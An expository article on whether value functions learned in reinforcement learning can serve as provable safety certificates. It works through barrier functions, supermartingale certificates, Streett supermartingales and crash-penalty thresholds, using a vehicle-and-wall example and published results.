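# Can reward design make a learned policy's safety provable? Value functions as safety certificates

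## Rewards, policies and the claims that need telling apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the program to increase the total reward over time. This procedure doesn't prove anything about what the program will do afterwards. A simulated robot may stay upright through a hundred thousand trials and fall in the next, and the fall will barely change its average reward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports growing interest in using the method for autonomous driving and energy systems, and in those fields even one such failure may be unacceptable.

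Between 2021 and 2026, several research groups worked out a partial answer. Many training methods estimate, more or less as a by-product, a function that predicts how much reward lies ahead from each situation. Under certain rewards, this function can also serve as a safety certificate. A computer can check a certificate's conditions one step at a time, and if they hold everywhere, that proves the system never does what its designer has forbidden. How much such a proof is worth depends on exactly what it proves, and stating that precisely requires some vocabulary.

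### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set $S$ of environment states, a set $A$ of actions, and a rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the program takes action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function $r(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition. The set of states may be finite, like the squares of a board, or continuous, like the positions and speeds of a car. This distinction matters a good deal when someone has to check a condition at every state.

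A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Today it is usually a neural network. Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the standard choice is a discounted sum. This sum multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 after that, so even a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a finite total, $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

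The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of all rewards from there on. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, define it by such a sum, which written out term by term is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^{2} R_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; S_0=s\right],$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $R_t = r(S_t,A_t,S_{t+1})$ is the reward for that step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that may happen under $\pi$. The sum runs over an infinite future, but the same function also obeys a rule about a single step. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state to which that step leads:

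$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s,A_0,S_1) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S_1) \;\middle|\; S_0=s\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation. The best value function, $V^*$, takes in each state the highest value that any policy can reach there, and it obeys the same equation with a maximum over actions:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,S_1) + \gamma V^{*}(S_1) \;\middle|\; S_0=s,\, A_0=a\right].$$

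A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is a best, or optimal, policy for that reward.

Training methods use the one-step form. They compare the two sides of the Bellman equation on transitions the program has experienced, and adjust the network to shrink the difference. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* that this adjustment acts only on states in the data, and that a trial that stops at the moment of failure may never reach most of the unsafe states.

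### A vehicle and a wall

A toy example illustrates most of the later distinctions. A vehicle is at a whole-number distance $d$ from a wall, between 0 and 10, and has a whole-number speed $v$ between 0 and 3. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, staying within that range, and then moves closer to the wall by its new speed. At $d = 0$ the bumper touches the wall, which is allowed. Any state with $d$ below 0 is a crash. The crash states make up the unsafe set, the states that the designer declares must never be entered. There are 11 × 4 = 44 non-crash states $(d,v)$.

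Some of the 44 states are irrecoverable, meaning that they are not yet unsafe but no sequence of actions from them avoids the unsafe set. Tan and colleagues give the example of a fast car on a slippery surface, so close to an obstacle that maximum braking cannot prevent a collision. To find the irrecoverable states here, we only need to check full braking, because any other sequence of actions leaves the vehicle at least as fast at every later step and so carries it at least as far. A vehicle that brakes fully from speed $v$ moves $v-1$ units, then $v-2$, and so on down to 0, for a total of $v(v-1)/2$. It avoids the wall exactly when $d$ is at least that large.

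| Speed $v$ | Distance covered under full braking | Distances from which a crash is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

So exactly four states are irrecoverable: (0,2), (0,3), (1,3) and (2,3). From (2,3), full braking brings the vehicle to (0,2) without a crash, but the next step takes it to $d = -1$, where it crashes. Someone checking only for crashes would see nothing wrong in either state, although the crash is already certain in both.

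Now let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the reward be 1 for each step that ends without a crash and 0 for a crash, which ends the trial. Under the policy that always brakes, the state (3,3) leads through (1,2) and (0,1) to (0,0), where the vehicle stays forever, so (3,3) has value 10. Under a policy that always holds its speed, (3,3) leads to (0,3) and then into the wall, so its value is 1. From (2,3), no policy earns more than 1. With a reward like this, a state's value carries information about whether the vehicle can still avoid a crash.

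### Safety and liveness

Never crashing is a safety property. Computer scientists have used the term since the 1970s, when Leslie Lamport introduced it in work on concurrent programs, for requirements that something bad never happens. A run that violates such a requirement does so at a definite step, and nothing later repairs it. Marzari and colleagues put the requirement formally. Let $\mathcal{X}_0$ be the set of permitted starting states and $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ the unsafe set; then

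$$\forall s_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ \forall t \ge 0:\quad s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for instance that the vehicle reaches the wall. No finite part of a run can show that the property is violated, because the good event may still happen later. A vehicle parked at $d = 10$ is safe but never reaches the wall, so a useful specification (the formal statement of what counts as correct behaviour) often combines safety and liveness. One of the specifications in Abate and colleagues' experiments requires a program in a maze to eventually reach a certain region and never enter the holes.

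Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Arrives within twenty steps" is a safety property because a vehicle that has not arrived after the twentieth step has observably violated it. The two kinds of requirement also need different proofs. To prove safety, it is enough to find an invariant, which is a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves once inside. A proof of liveness must also show progress, typically through a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

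### Testing and proof

The obvious way to check whether a policy is safe is to run it many times. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ trials all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So $n$ trials without a failure support, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of at most about $3/n$, which is 1 in 100 for 300 trials. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, warns against reading zero observed events as proof that a treatment causes none. It also tells reviewers to check how long patients were followed. Trial length matters for policies too, because the safety property covers every $t$ and a trial of 500 steps does not test step 501.

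The rule requires a lot of testing at the failure rates that matter. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

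The same arithmetic applies to learned policies in simulation. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Demonstrating a rate that low by the $3/n$ rule takes about 330,000 episodes without a fall, more than the training took.

More computing power would shorten the wait, but the bound would still hold only for the distribution from which the trials came. Ordinary tests of the humanoid drew its starting poses at random from a fixed distribution. Uesato and colleagues then trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the policy, and ran episodes from the poses it rated most dangerous. Across five trained agents, the median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. Only the choice of starting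 poses differed between the two kinds of test, and whoever deploys a policy seldom controls that choice.

A proof does not rely on a distribution. For example, we can prove that always braking is safe from the vehicle's 40 recoverable states, those with $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. From speed 1 or more, one step of braking leads to speed $v-1$ and distance $d-(v-1)$. That distance is at least $(v-1)(v-2)/2$, so the new state satisfies the same inequality. At speed 0 the vehicle stays where it is. Every step from one of the 40 states therefore leads to one of the 40, and none of them is a crash, so the vehicle never crashes, however long it runs and whichever of the 40 it starts in. In a system this small, one could also simulate every case to the end. The one-step argument is more useful when the states are continuous or the dynamics are random. In those settings, researchers use barrier functions and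 supermartingales, two kinds of certificate that extend the same idea.

### Four claims

When somebody describes a learned policy as provably safe, the description may rest on any of four claims:

1. The best policy for the reward is safe.
2. The value function under that reward is a certificate.
3. The trained network passes the certificate's check.
4. The deployed system is safe.

Whether the best policy is safe depends only on the reward and the MDP, not on any network. The best policy can easily be unsafe. If the vehicle's reward were the distance it covers, with no deduction for a crash, the best policy at (0,0) would drive into the wall, since standing still earns nothing. Even a safe best policy may be of little help, because training may stop short of it. Abate and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on learning from logical specifications. That work could guarantee that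 the optimal policy maximises the probability of meeting the specification, but it left open what a trained policy does, except in finite MDPs, where an exhaustive algorithm can check the policy after training.

The theorems that establish value functions as certificates concern exact mathematical functions, and they cover different value functions. Tan and colleagues prove a result about the optimal value function in a deterministic MDP. Abate and colleagues allow random dynamics and consider the value function of a given policy, assuming that this policy already meets the specification with probability one. Their method is not circular in use, even though it assumes what one wants to verify, because the theorem only explains why the check should succeed, and the check itself doesn't rely on any of the theorem's assumptions about the policy.

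Whether a trained network passes depends on the particular network. Tan and colleagues trained networks on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. Their plainest networks averaged a return of 493 out of a maximum of 500, yet the candidate barrier functions built from them met the required conditions at only about 48 percent of sampled states. Networks with a bounded output scored the full 500, but their barrier functions still met the conditions at only 75 percent. A high return shows that the policy does well along the paths it takes, but a certificate has to be correct off those paths too. Further changes to the training brought the figure close to 100 percent, but some runs still ended in failure when the researchers used their best design to override the unsafe choices of a random policy.

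The claim that matters to people outside the field is that the deployed system is safe, which is about the physical world. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions, and models of them do not quite fit.

Not every claim in the list supports the next. Even if the best policy is safe, a network that falls short of it may still be unsafe. If a network passes a sound check, the result does not depend on the theorems about exact values because, as Abate and colleagues stress, a function that meets the conditions is a valid certificate however it was obtained. The reward theorems give a good reason to try the value function as a candidate, but the guarantee comes from the check, and it extends to the deployed system only as far as the checker and the model can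 be trusted.

### The verification gap

The verification gap is everything someone must still show to prove that a policy trained on a safety reward is safe in use. It has three parts.

Network error is the difference between the function the network learned and the true value function. Abate and colleagues computed their values exactly, on finite MDPs. They leave open how error affects the certificate when values are estimated from samples, and neural networks add approximation error to that.

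A checker is a program that decides whether a certificate's conditions hold at every state. It is sound if it never passes a certificate whose conditions fail at some state. Checking only a sample of states is not sound, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge of their own measurements. For example, a checker that looked at 43 of the vehicle's 44 states and skipped (2,3) could pass a function that wrongly counts (2,3) as safe.

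Model accuracy is how closely the world model, the mathematical description the checker uses, matches the world. Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail in one step out of a hundred, and the model leaves this out. From (3,3) the vehicle must brake successfully three times in a row to avoid a crash. The probability of a crash is therefore $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3 percent, even though (3,3) is safe according to the proof. The proof is valid, but only for a vehicle whose brakes always work. Tan and colleagues concede that provable guarantees are impossible when the dynamics are a complete black box.

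All three parts take the unsafe set as given. If a pedestrian is in front of the wall and the specification covers only the wall, closing the gap completely would not protect the pedestrian.

The parts also differ in how easily the developer can detect their errors. If the checker is sound, a network error large enough to matter makes the check fail, so the developer knows there is no proof. But with an unsound checker or a wrong model, the check can pass and the vehicle can still crash.

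## What makes a function a safety certificate

Every kind of certificate comes with conditions on single steps and a theorem that if the conditions hold, a claim about all future behaviour follows. Somebody has to prove the theorem only once, but users must check the conditions for each system. For the braking vehicle, the certificate was a set of 40 states and the theorem was a short induction.

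### Invariants

In a deterministic system, let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. A set $I$ proves that a policy $\pi$ is safe if it meets three conditions:

1. Every permitted starting state is in $I$.
2. No unsafe state is in $I$.
3. For every $s$ in $I$, the next state $f(s,\pi(s))$ is also in $I$.

The starting state is in $I$, and whenever the state at step $t$ is in $I$, so is the state at step $t+1$, so every state of the run is in $I$ and none is unsafe. In a random system, the same argument works if the next state is in $I$ with probability one.

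A set without unsafe states need not be an invariant. For example, the vehicle's 44 non-crash states are not an invariant under the policy that always brakes, because (0,2), (0,3) and (1,3) lead directly to a crash. Deleting these three leaves 41 states, which are still not an invariant because (2,3) leads to the deleted state (0,2). Deleting (2,3) as well leaves the 40 recoverable states, each of which leads to a state in the set. In a finite system, this deletion procedure always terminates with the largest safe invariant for the policy.

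### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes such a set with a number for each state instead of a list. In the version that Tan and colleagues use, a function $h$ is a barrier function if, for some fixed $\alpha$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$,

$$h(s) < 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe } s,$$

$$\text{and wherever } h(s) \ge 0, \text{ some action } a \text{ gives } \; h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s).$$

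Soundness follows from the sign of $h$. If $h(s)$ is at least 0, then so is $(1-\alpha)h(s)$, so the action in question leads to another state where $h$ is at least 0. A policy that always picks such an action stays among these states, none of which is unsafe, so the set of states with $h \ge 0$ is invariant under that policy.

The constant $\alpha$ limits how much of its margin $h$ the system may lose in one step. With $\alpha = 1$, $h$ may drop to 0 in a single step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value in Tan and colleagues' experiments, at least 90 percent of $h$ must remain after each step.

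For the vehicle, a natural choice is

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

the distance that would remain to the wall if the vehicle braked fully from now on. In a crash state $d$ is negative and the subtracted term is at least 0, so $h$ is negative. One step of braking from speed 1 or more lowers both $d$ and the subtracted term by $v-1$, so it keeps $h$ exactly where it was. At speed 0 nothing changes. The condition therefore holds for every $\alpha$. The numbers for two states show what the other actions do.

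| State | $h$ now | After braking | After holding speed | After accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | 4 | (4,1), $h=4$ | (3,2), $h=2$ | (2,3), $h=-1$ |
| (3,3) | 0 | (1,2), $h=0$ | (0,3), $h=-3$ | already at top speed |

At (5,2) with $\alpha = 0.1$, the condition requires an action that keeps $h$ at 3.6 or more, and only braking does. With $\alpha = 0.5$, holding speed would also be acceptable. At (3,3) there is no margin left, so the vehicle has to brake.

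The simpler candidate $h = d$ is also negative in every crash state, but it fails at (0,2), where $h$ is 0 and even the best action brings it to −1. A barrier function must be negative in every irrecoverable state, because some policy keeps the system safe from any state where the function is at least 0.

The definition only requires that a suitable action exists. A policy that accelerates at (5,2) will crash, even though $h$ is a valid barrier function. To prove that a particular policy is safe, one has to show that the action it takes meets the condition. Alternatively, one can use $h$ as a filter that overrides the policy whenever its chosen action would lower $h$ too far.

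### Why the check is easier than the search

Each condition involves only one state and the states that can follow it, so the check doesn't depend on how long the system runs. For the vehicle, this means checking at most three actions in each of 40 states, without simulating a whole run. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) describes certificates for random systems as "locally checkable proof rules", and the description also applies to barrier functions. The check can still take a lot of computation, because the conditions must hold at every state and a continuous system has infinitely many.

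Finding a certificate is harder because a suitable $h$ has to encode, for every state, whether the system can still avoid trouble arbitrarily far ahead. We had a formula for the vehicle's braking distance, but nobody has such a formula for a robot with a dozen joints. The deletion procedure doesn't help much either, because even with only ten values for each joint's position and speed, it has to go through $10^{24}$ states.

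One way to find a certificate is to fix the form of the function and search for its coefficients. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) do this with polynomials in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*. If the system's equations are also polynomial and a certificate of a known degree exists, an algorithm can in principle find it. Because this takes so much computation, they suggest in practice picking a degree, searching, and perhaps raising the degree until the allotted time runs out. The search may end with a bound that is true but uninformative.

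The soundness proof for barrier functions uses only the two inequalities, so it applies whether an engineer guessed the function, a polynomial solver computed it, or a network learned it from a reward.

### Valid but useless

The function that is −1 everywhere is a barrier function for any system. It is negative on all unsafe states, and the other condition holds because $h$ is never at least 0. But it proves no state safe, and Tan and colleagues call such functions trivial. For the vehicle, a slightly better barrier function assigns 0 to the 11 non-crash states with speed 0 and −1 to everything else. It proves that a stopped vehicle can stay stopped. The braking-distance function proves 40 of the 44 non-crash states safe, and no valid function can prove more.

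Tan and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of sampled states at which $h$ is at least 0, alongside validity, the share at which both conditions hold. Bounding the output of their networks raised validity but lowered coverage from 77 to 48 percent. Coverage also tended to fall as validity rose during training. This is expected, because classifying fewer states as safe leaves fewer chances for error.

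Losing some validity is much worse than losing the same amount of coverage. A valid function with 50 percent coverage fully proves safety for half of the states, while one with 99 percent validity doesn't prove anything yet, because a run may pass through the states where the conditions fail. Coverage matters mainly at the states where the system will start.

### Random systems

In a random system, the next state isn't fixed, so a certificate has to constrain an average. A supermartingale is a function $V$ whose expected value at the next step is never above its present value. To bound the probability that a system leaves a region $I$, we need a supermartingale that is nowhere negative, and at least 1 outside the region:

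$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V(S_1)\mid S_0=s] \le V(s) \quad \text{for } s \in I, \qquad V(s) \ge 1 \quad \text{for } s \notin I.$$

The probability of ever leaving $I$ from a starting state $s_0$ is then at most $V(s_0)$. To see why, let $T$ be the first step at which the system is outside $I$, and record $V$ along the run, but stop updating the record at step $T$. Call the recorded value $M_t$. It doesn't rise on average, so its expected value stays at or below $V(s_0)$. If the system has left $I$ by step $t$, the record is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore

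$$\Pr(T \le t) \le \mathbb{E}[M_t] \le V(s_0).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so the bound holds for the whole infinite future.

Take the vehicle whose brakes fail in one step out of a hundred, so that its speed stays the same in that step. Let $I$ be the 40 recoverable states, with $V = v/100$ inside $I$ and $V = 1$ outside. At speed $v \ge 1$, the brakes work with probability 0.99, which brings $V$ down to $(v-1)/100$. Otherwise $V$ becomes at most 1. The expected next value is at most

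$$0.99\cdot\frac{v-1}{100} + 0.01 = \frac{v}{100} - \frac{v-1}{10{,}000},$$

which is never more than $v/100$. At speed 0, nothing changes. So $V$ meets the conditions, and the vehicle crashes with probability at most 3 percent from any recoverable state at top speed. From (3,3) the true figure is 2.97 percent, so the bound is nearly exact. From (10,3), where the vehicle can afford a failure or two, the true figure is about two in a million. The certificate is just as valid there, but very loose.

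Without the requirement that $V$ is never negative, the proof can fail. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and a fair coin moves it up or down by 1 at each step. A fair random walk reaches every integer with probability one, so the counter eventually reaches 1. But the function $V(x) = x$ doesn't change on average, equals 1 at the target and equals 0 at the start, so it would give a bound of 0 on the probability of reaching 1. This bound is wrong because runs with large negative values offset the runs that have already reached the target.

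If $V(s_0)$ is 0, the system stays in $I$ almost surely (with probability one). A certificate that proves this is called an almost-sure certificate, and one that only bounds the probability of leaving $I$ is called a quantitative certificate. The vehicle with unreliable brakes has an almost-sure certificate at speed 0 but can't have one at (3,3), where a crash remains possible.

For safety, a quantitative certificate always exists. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy point out that the probability of ever leaving $I$ itself meets the conditions, because it equals its own average over the next states inside $I$ and equals 1 outside. So if the failure probability is below some bound, there is a certificate for that bound, in both finite and continuous systems. This doesn't give us a method for finding a certificate, because the function is the probability we wanted to know.

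### An almost-sure claim that failed

Control engineers have adapted barrier functions to noisy systems in continuous time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) introduced two constructions and claimed that both guarantee safety with probability one. One, the zero barrier function, requires that wherever $h$ is positive, some control keeps the drift of $h$ (its average rate of change) at or above $-h$.

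Clark and Fan (2023) refuted this claim with a counterexample in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Brownian motion is continuous random movement with no preferred direction. Let the safe region be $x \ge 0$, and let $h(x) = x$. The drift is 0, which is above $-x$ for every positive $x$, so $h$ meets the condition. If the claim were true, Brownian motion starting at 0 would never become negative. But its position at any later time follows a normal distribution with mean 0, so it is negative with probability one half.

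The faulty proof split time at the moments when $h$ rises above some level or falls back below it, and gave a bound on each interval. This covers the whole future only if those moments increase without bound. But Brownian motion crosses back over a level immediately after reaching it, so all the moments coincide and the proof covers nothing after the first crossing.

The reciprocal barrier function, the other construction, grows without limit as the system approaches the boundary. Its original proof used the same technique, but So and colleagues found a different one and showed that the guarantee holds. They also derived a corrected condition for $h$. If $\mu$ is the drift of $h$ and $\sigma$ is the size of its noise, the controller must ensure that

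$$\mu \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{h} - h^2\,\alpha_3(h),$$

where $\alpha_3$ is an increasing function that is 0 at 0. As $h$ approaches 0, the term $\sigma^2/h$ grows without limit unless the noise fades, and the controller has to push back equally hard. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also noted that reciprocal functions need unbounded control at the boundary. Even an unbounded push may not be enough. So and colleagues show that with constant noise and a drift of $h^{-1/2}$, the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability, because the drift grows too slowly.

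Every motor has a maximum force. When a machine's force is limited and the noise acting on it doesn't fade, the most anyone can prove is a bound on the probability of failure. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) therefore gives one set of conditions for almost-sure safety and a separate barrier function for estimating the probability of staying safe.

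According to So and colleagues, five later papers used the incorrect guarantee. Because the mistake was in the theorem, even checking its condition correctly at every state would not have proved safety.

### Streett supermartingales

The certificates described so far prove that something never happens. To cover liveness too, researchers often express a specification through Streett pairs. A Streett pair consists of two sets of states, $A$ and $B$, and a run satisfies the pair if it visits $A$ only finitely often or visits $B$ infinitely often. For example, "return to the charging station again and again" is the pair in which $A$ contains all states and $B$ contains the station. Every specification in linear temporal logic, a standard formal language for requirements on infinite runs, translates into one or more such pairs. The translation adds to the state a small memory that records what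 has happened so far.

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced a certificate for these pairs. In the form that Abate and colleagues use in their work on value functions, it consists of a set $I$ and a function $W \ge 0$ on $I$. The system starts in $I$ and remains there, both with probability one. For some constant $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[W(S_1)\mid S_0=s] \le W(s)-\varepsilon \quad \text{for } s \in I \text{ in } A \text{ but not in } B,$$

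$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[W(S_1)\mid S_0=s] \le W(s) \quad \text{for } s \in I \text{ in neither set}.$$

The set $I$ is the supporting invariant, and $W$ is the Streett supermartingale. This version lets $W$ rise by any amount in $B$. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) gives the more usual version, in which $W$ may rise by at most a constant in $B$.

Soundness again follows because $W$ can't go below 0. Each visit to $A$ outside $B$ lowers $W$ by at least $\varepsilon$ on average, so the expected number of such visits before the next visit to $B$ is at most $W(s)/\varepsilon$, and the number is finite with probability one. This also holds from every later state, so a run that keeps visiting $A$ must also keep visiting $B$. For the vehicle with reliable brakes, $W = v$ proves that always braking eventually brings it to a permanent stop. Here $A$ contains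 the states with positive speed, $B$ is empty, and $W$ falls by 1 at each step until the vehicle stops.

Without a supporting invariant, $W$ would have to meet its conditions even at states where the specification is false. The 2024 paper describes a process on the integers that keeps returning to even numbers only if it starts from a positive number. A function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers is enough on the positive numbers, but on the negative numbers $W$ would have to decrease forever, which a non-negative function can't do.

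Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extended this to probabilities by combining two functions. $V$ bounds the probability of leaving a region $I$, and $W$ proves that runs that stay in $I$ satisfy the specification. They showed that for any Streett specification and any margin $\delta > 0$, there is a region $I$ such that runs that stay in it satisfy the specification almost surely, and the probability of staying is within $\delta$ of the true probability of satisfying the specification. In finite systems the two probabilities can be equal. In one of their examples, a gambler starts with 10 coins, wins each round with probability 0.51, and goes broke with probability about 0.6703. If the region contains all amounts below 50, the certificate proves a lower bound of 0.62 on that probability, and raising the limit to 200 improves the bound to 0.6702.

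That result guarantees the region but not the function $W$, which sometimes doesn't exist. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casino that lends without limit. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent and slightly unfavourable while he is in debt. With probability one, he eventually falls into debt and stays there. But the expected number of rounds before he first falls into debt is infinite. A Streett supermartingale would bound this number by $W(s)/\varepsilon$, so no certificate of this kind can prove the specification, even though it is true.

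Their solution splits the proof between two functions. The first shows that a gambler in debt has a limited chance of ever becoming solvent again, and the second shows that he does reach debt. In the casino, the second function doesn't have to fall on average, as long as it never rises on average and falls by 1 with probability one half. If the system's states can be put in a list, finite or endless, such certificates can prove every Streett specification that holds almost surely, and they can prove any true probability to within an arbitrarily small margin. How to handle continuous state spaces, which most robots have, and how to construct the certificates automatically remain open problems.

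### What is left for the function in pure safety

A Streett pair can also express "never crash". Let the crash state be one the vehicle never leaves, let $A$ contain only that state, and let $B$ be empty. A run then visits $A$ infinitely often if and only if it crashes.

Suppose the supporting invariant $I$ contained the crash state $c$. The state after $c$ is always $c$ again, so the condition on $A$ would become

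$$W(c) \le W(c) - \varepsilon,$$

which is impossible. So $I$ must leave out the crash state, as Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also observe about failure states in one of their examples. But then $I$ contains no state of $A$ at all, and the only condition left for $W$ is that it doesn't rise on average. The constant function $W = 0$ satisfies it. What remains is a set that contains the starting states, excludes the crash and is never left, which is just the invariant from the beginning of this section. It carries the whole proof, and $W$ contributes nothing.

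This affects how much of a safety proof comes from a learned value function used as $W$. In their maze experiments, Abate and colleagues obtained the supporting invariant by computing a list of every state that the policy can reach from the start. If the list contains no hole, it proves that the policy is safe without any value function. For the specification "reach region b and never enter a hole", the value function is then needed only to prove that the policy reaches b. A maze of 400 cells is small enough to list, but in a continuous system, finding the invariant is the hard part. A Streett supermartingale doesn't supply the invariant. A barrier function does, because the states where it is non-negative form the invariant.

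## Whether the right reward makes the best policy safe

The first of the four claims, that the best policy for the reward is safe, is false for the vehicle rewarded for the distance it covers, because crashing does not reduce its reward. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for crashing. Designers usually choose the size of the penalty by trial and error, and if it is too small, the best policy still crashes.

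### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out conditions under which a penalty guarantees safety. They start from an ordinary task reward and subtract a penalty $p$ once, when the system enters the unsafe set. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The dynamics are deterministic.
2. The run ends when the system enters the unsafe set.
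3. Rewards are bounded.
4. There is a number $T$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every policy fails within $T$ steps.

Given these premises, there is a finite penalty threshold $p^*$ above which every best policy avoids failure from all recoverable states and collects as much task reward as any policy that never fails. The theorem also holds without the second premise if the penalty is larger.

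The proof relies on the system failing within $T$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state, which means that discounting shrinks the penalty $p$ by only a limited factor. The value of every irrecoverable state therefore falls without limit as $p$ grows. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its value stays the same. Once $p$ is large enough, every action that leads to an irrecoverable state is worth less than a safe alternative.

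Once the penalty $p$ is above the threshold, raising it further does no harm if values are exact. The best policy never incurs the penalty from a recoverable state, so the values of these states don't depend on $p$. In numerical work, however, Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the computation unstable.

The fourth premise always holds in a finite deterministic system. A run that avoided failure for more steps than there are states would visit some state twice. A policy could then repeat that loop forever, so the starting state would not be irrecoverable. In a continuous system the premise can fail, and if a policy can delay failure for an arbitrarily long time, discounting reduces any penalty to almost nothing. In continuous time, the premise conflicts with a standard assumption in control engineering, that a system's speed varies smoothly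 with its state. A common model of walking robots, for instance, implies that some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues reply that the model is wrong about such cases, citing simulations in which a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps.

### Why the threshold is hard to compute

For discrete time, the theorem comes with an explicit value:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

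Here $R_U$ is the highest reward available in an irrecoverable or unsafe state. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for any action that does not lead to a recoverable state, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that does. $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst recoverable state under the best policy that never fails. To use the formula, a designer has to know which states are irrecoverable, how long failure can take, and how well the best safe policy performs, and a designer who knew all that would have little need for the penalty.

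For the vehicle, let the reward be its new speed, even on a step that ends in a crash, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The longest delay is $T = 2$, from (2,3). The highest rewards are 3, and both $R_{\text{stay}}$ and $V_{\min}$ are 0, so the formula gives a penalty threshold of about 14.2. This is sufficient but about four times larger than necessary, because comparing the actions state by state shows that any penalty above about 3.6 is enough. State (5,2) determines this lower threshold. The fatal run with the highest return from there accelerates to (2,3), brakes to (0,2) and then accelerates into the wall, which earns 3 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 7.23 before the penalty. The best safe run earns 4.61. The penalty arrives after three steps and is discounted to 0.729 of its size, so it must exceed 2.62/0.729, or about 3.6.

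The threshold also depends heavily on how the designer describes the task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with $\gamma = 0.6$. When they rewarded it only for reaching its equilibrium, any positive penalty for failure was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect this reward even in states where failure was already unavoidable. When they subtracted reward for high speed and for thrust, staying safe meant losing reward, and the penalty had to be at least 136. They computed these thresholds from the value function on a grid of about 120,000 states, with the dynamics known.

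### A penalty based on the time to failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula that needs less information. They also assume deterministic dynamics, but they charge a penalty $C$ at every step after failure, forever. Suppose all rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and a fatal action puts the system in the unsafe set at most $H$ steps later, whatever it does next. Such an action brings at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on, so its value is at most

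$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A safe action leads to a state from which some policy never fails, so it is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The fatal action is worse if the first quantity is below the second, which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

Thomas and colleagues count $H$ from the irrecoverable state rather than from the action that leads into it, so their proof omits one step of reward and makes the bound slightly too low. Counting from the action, as above, corrects this.

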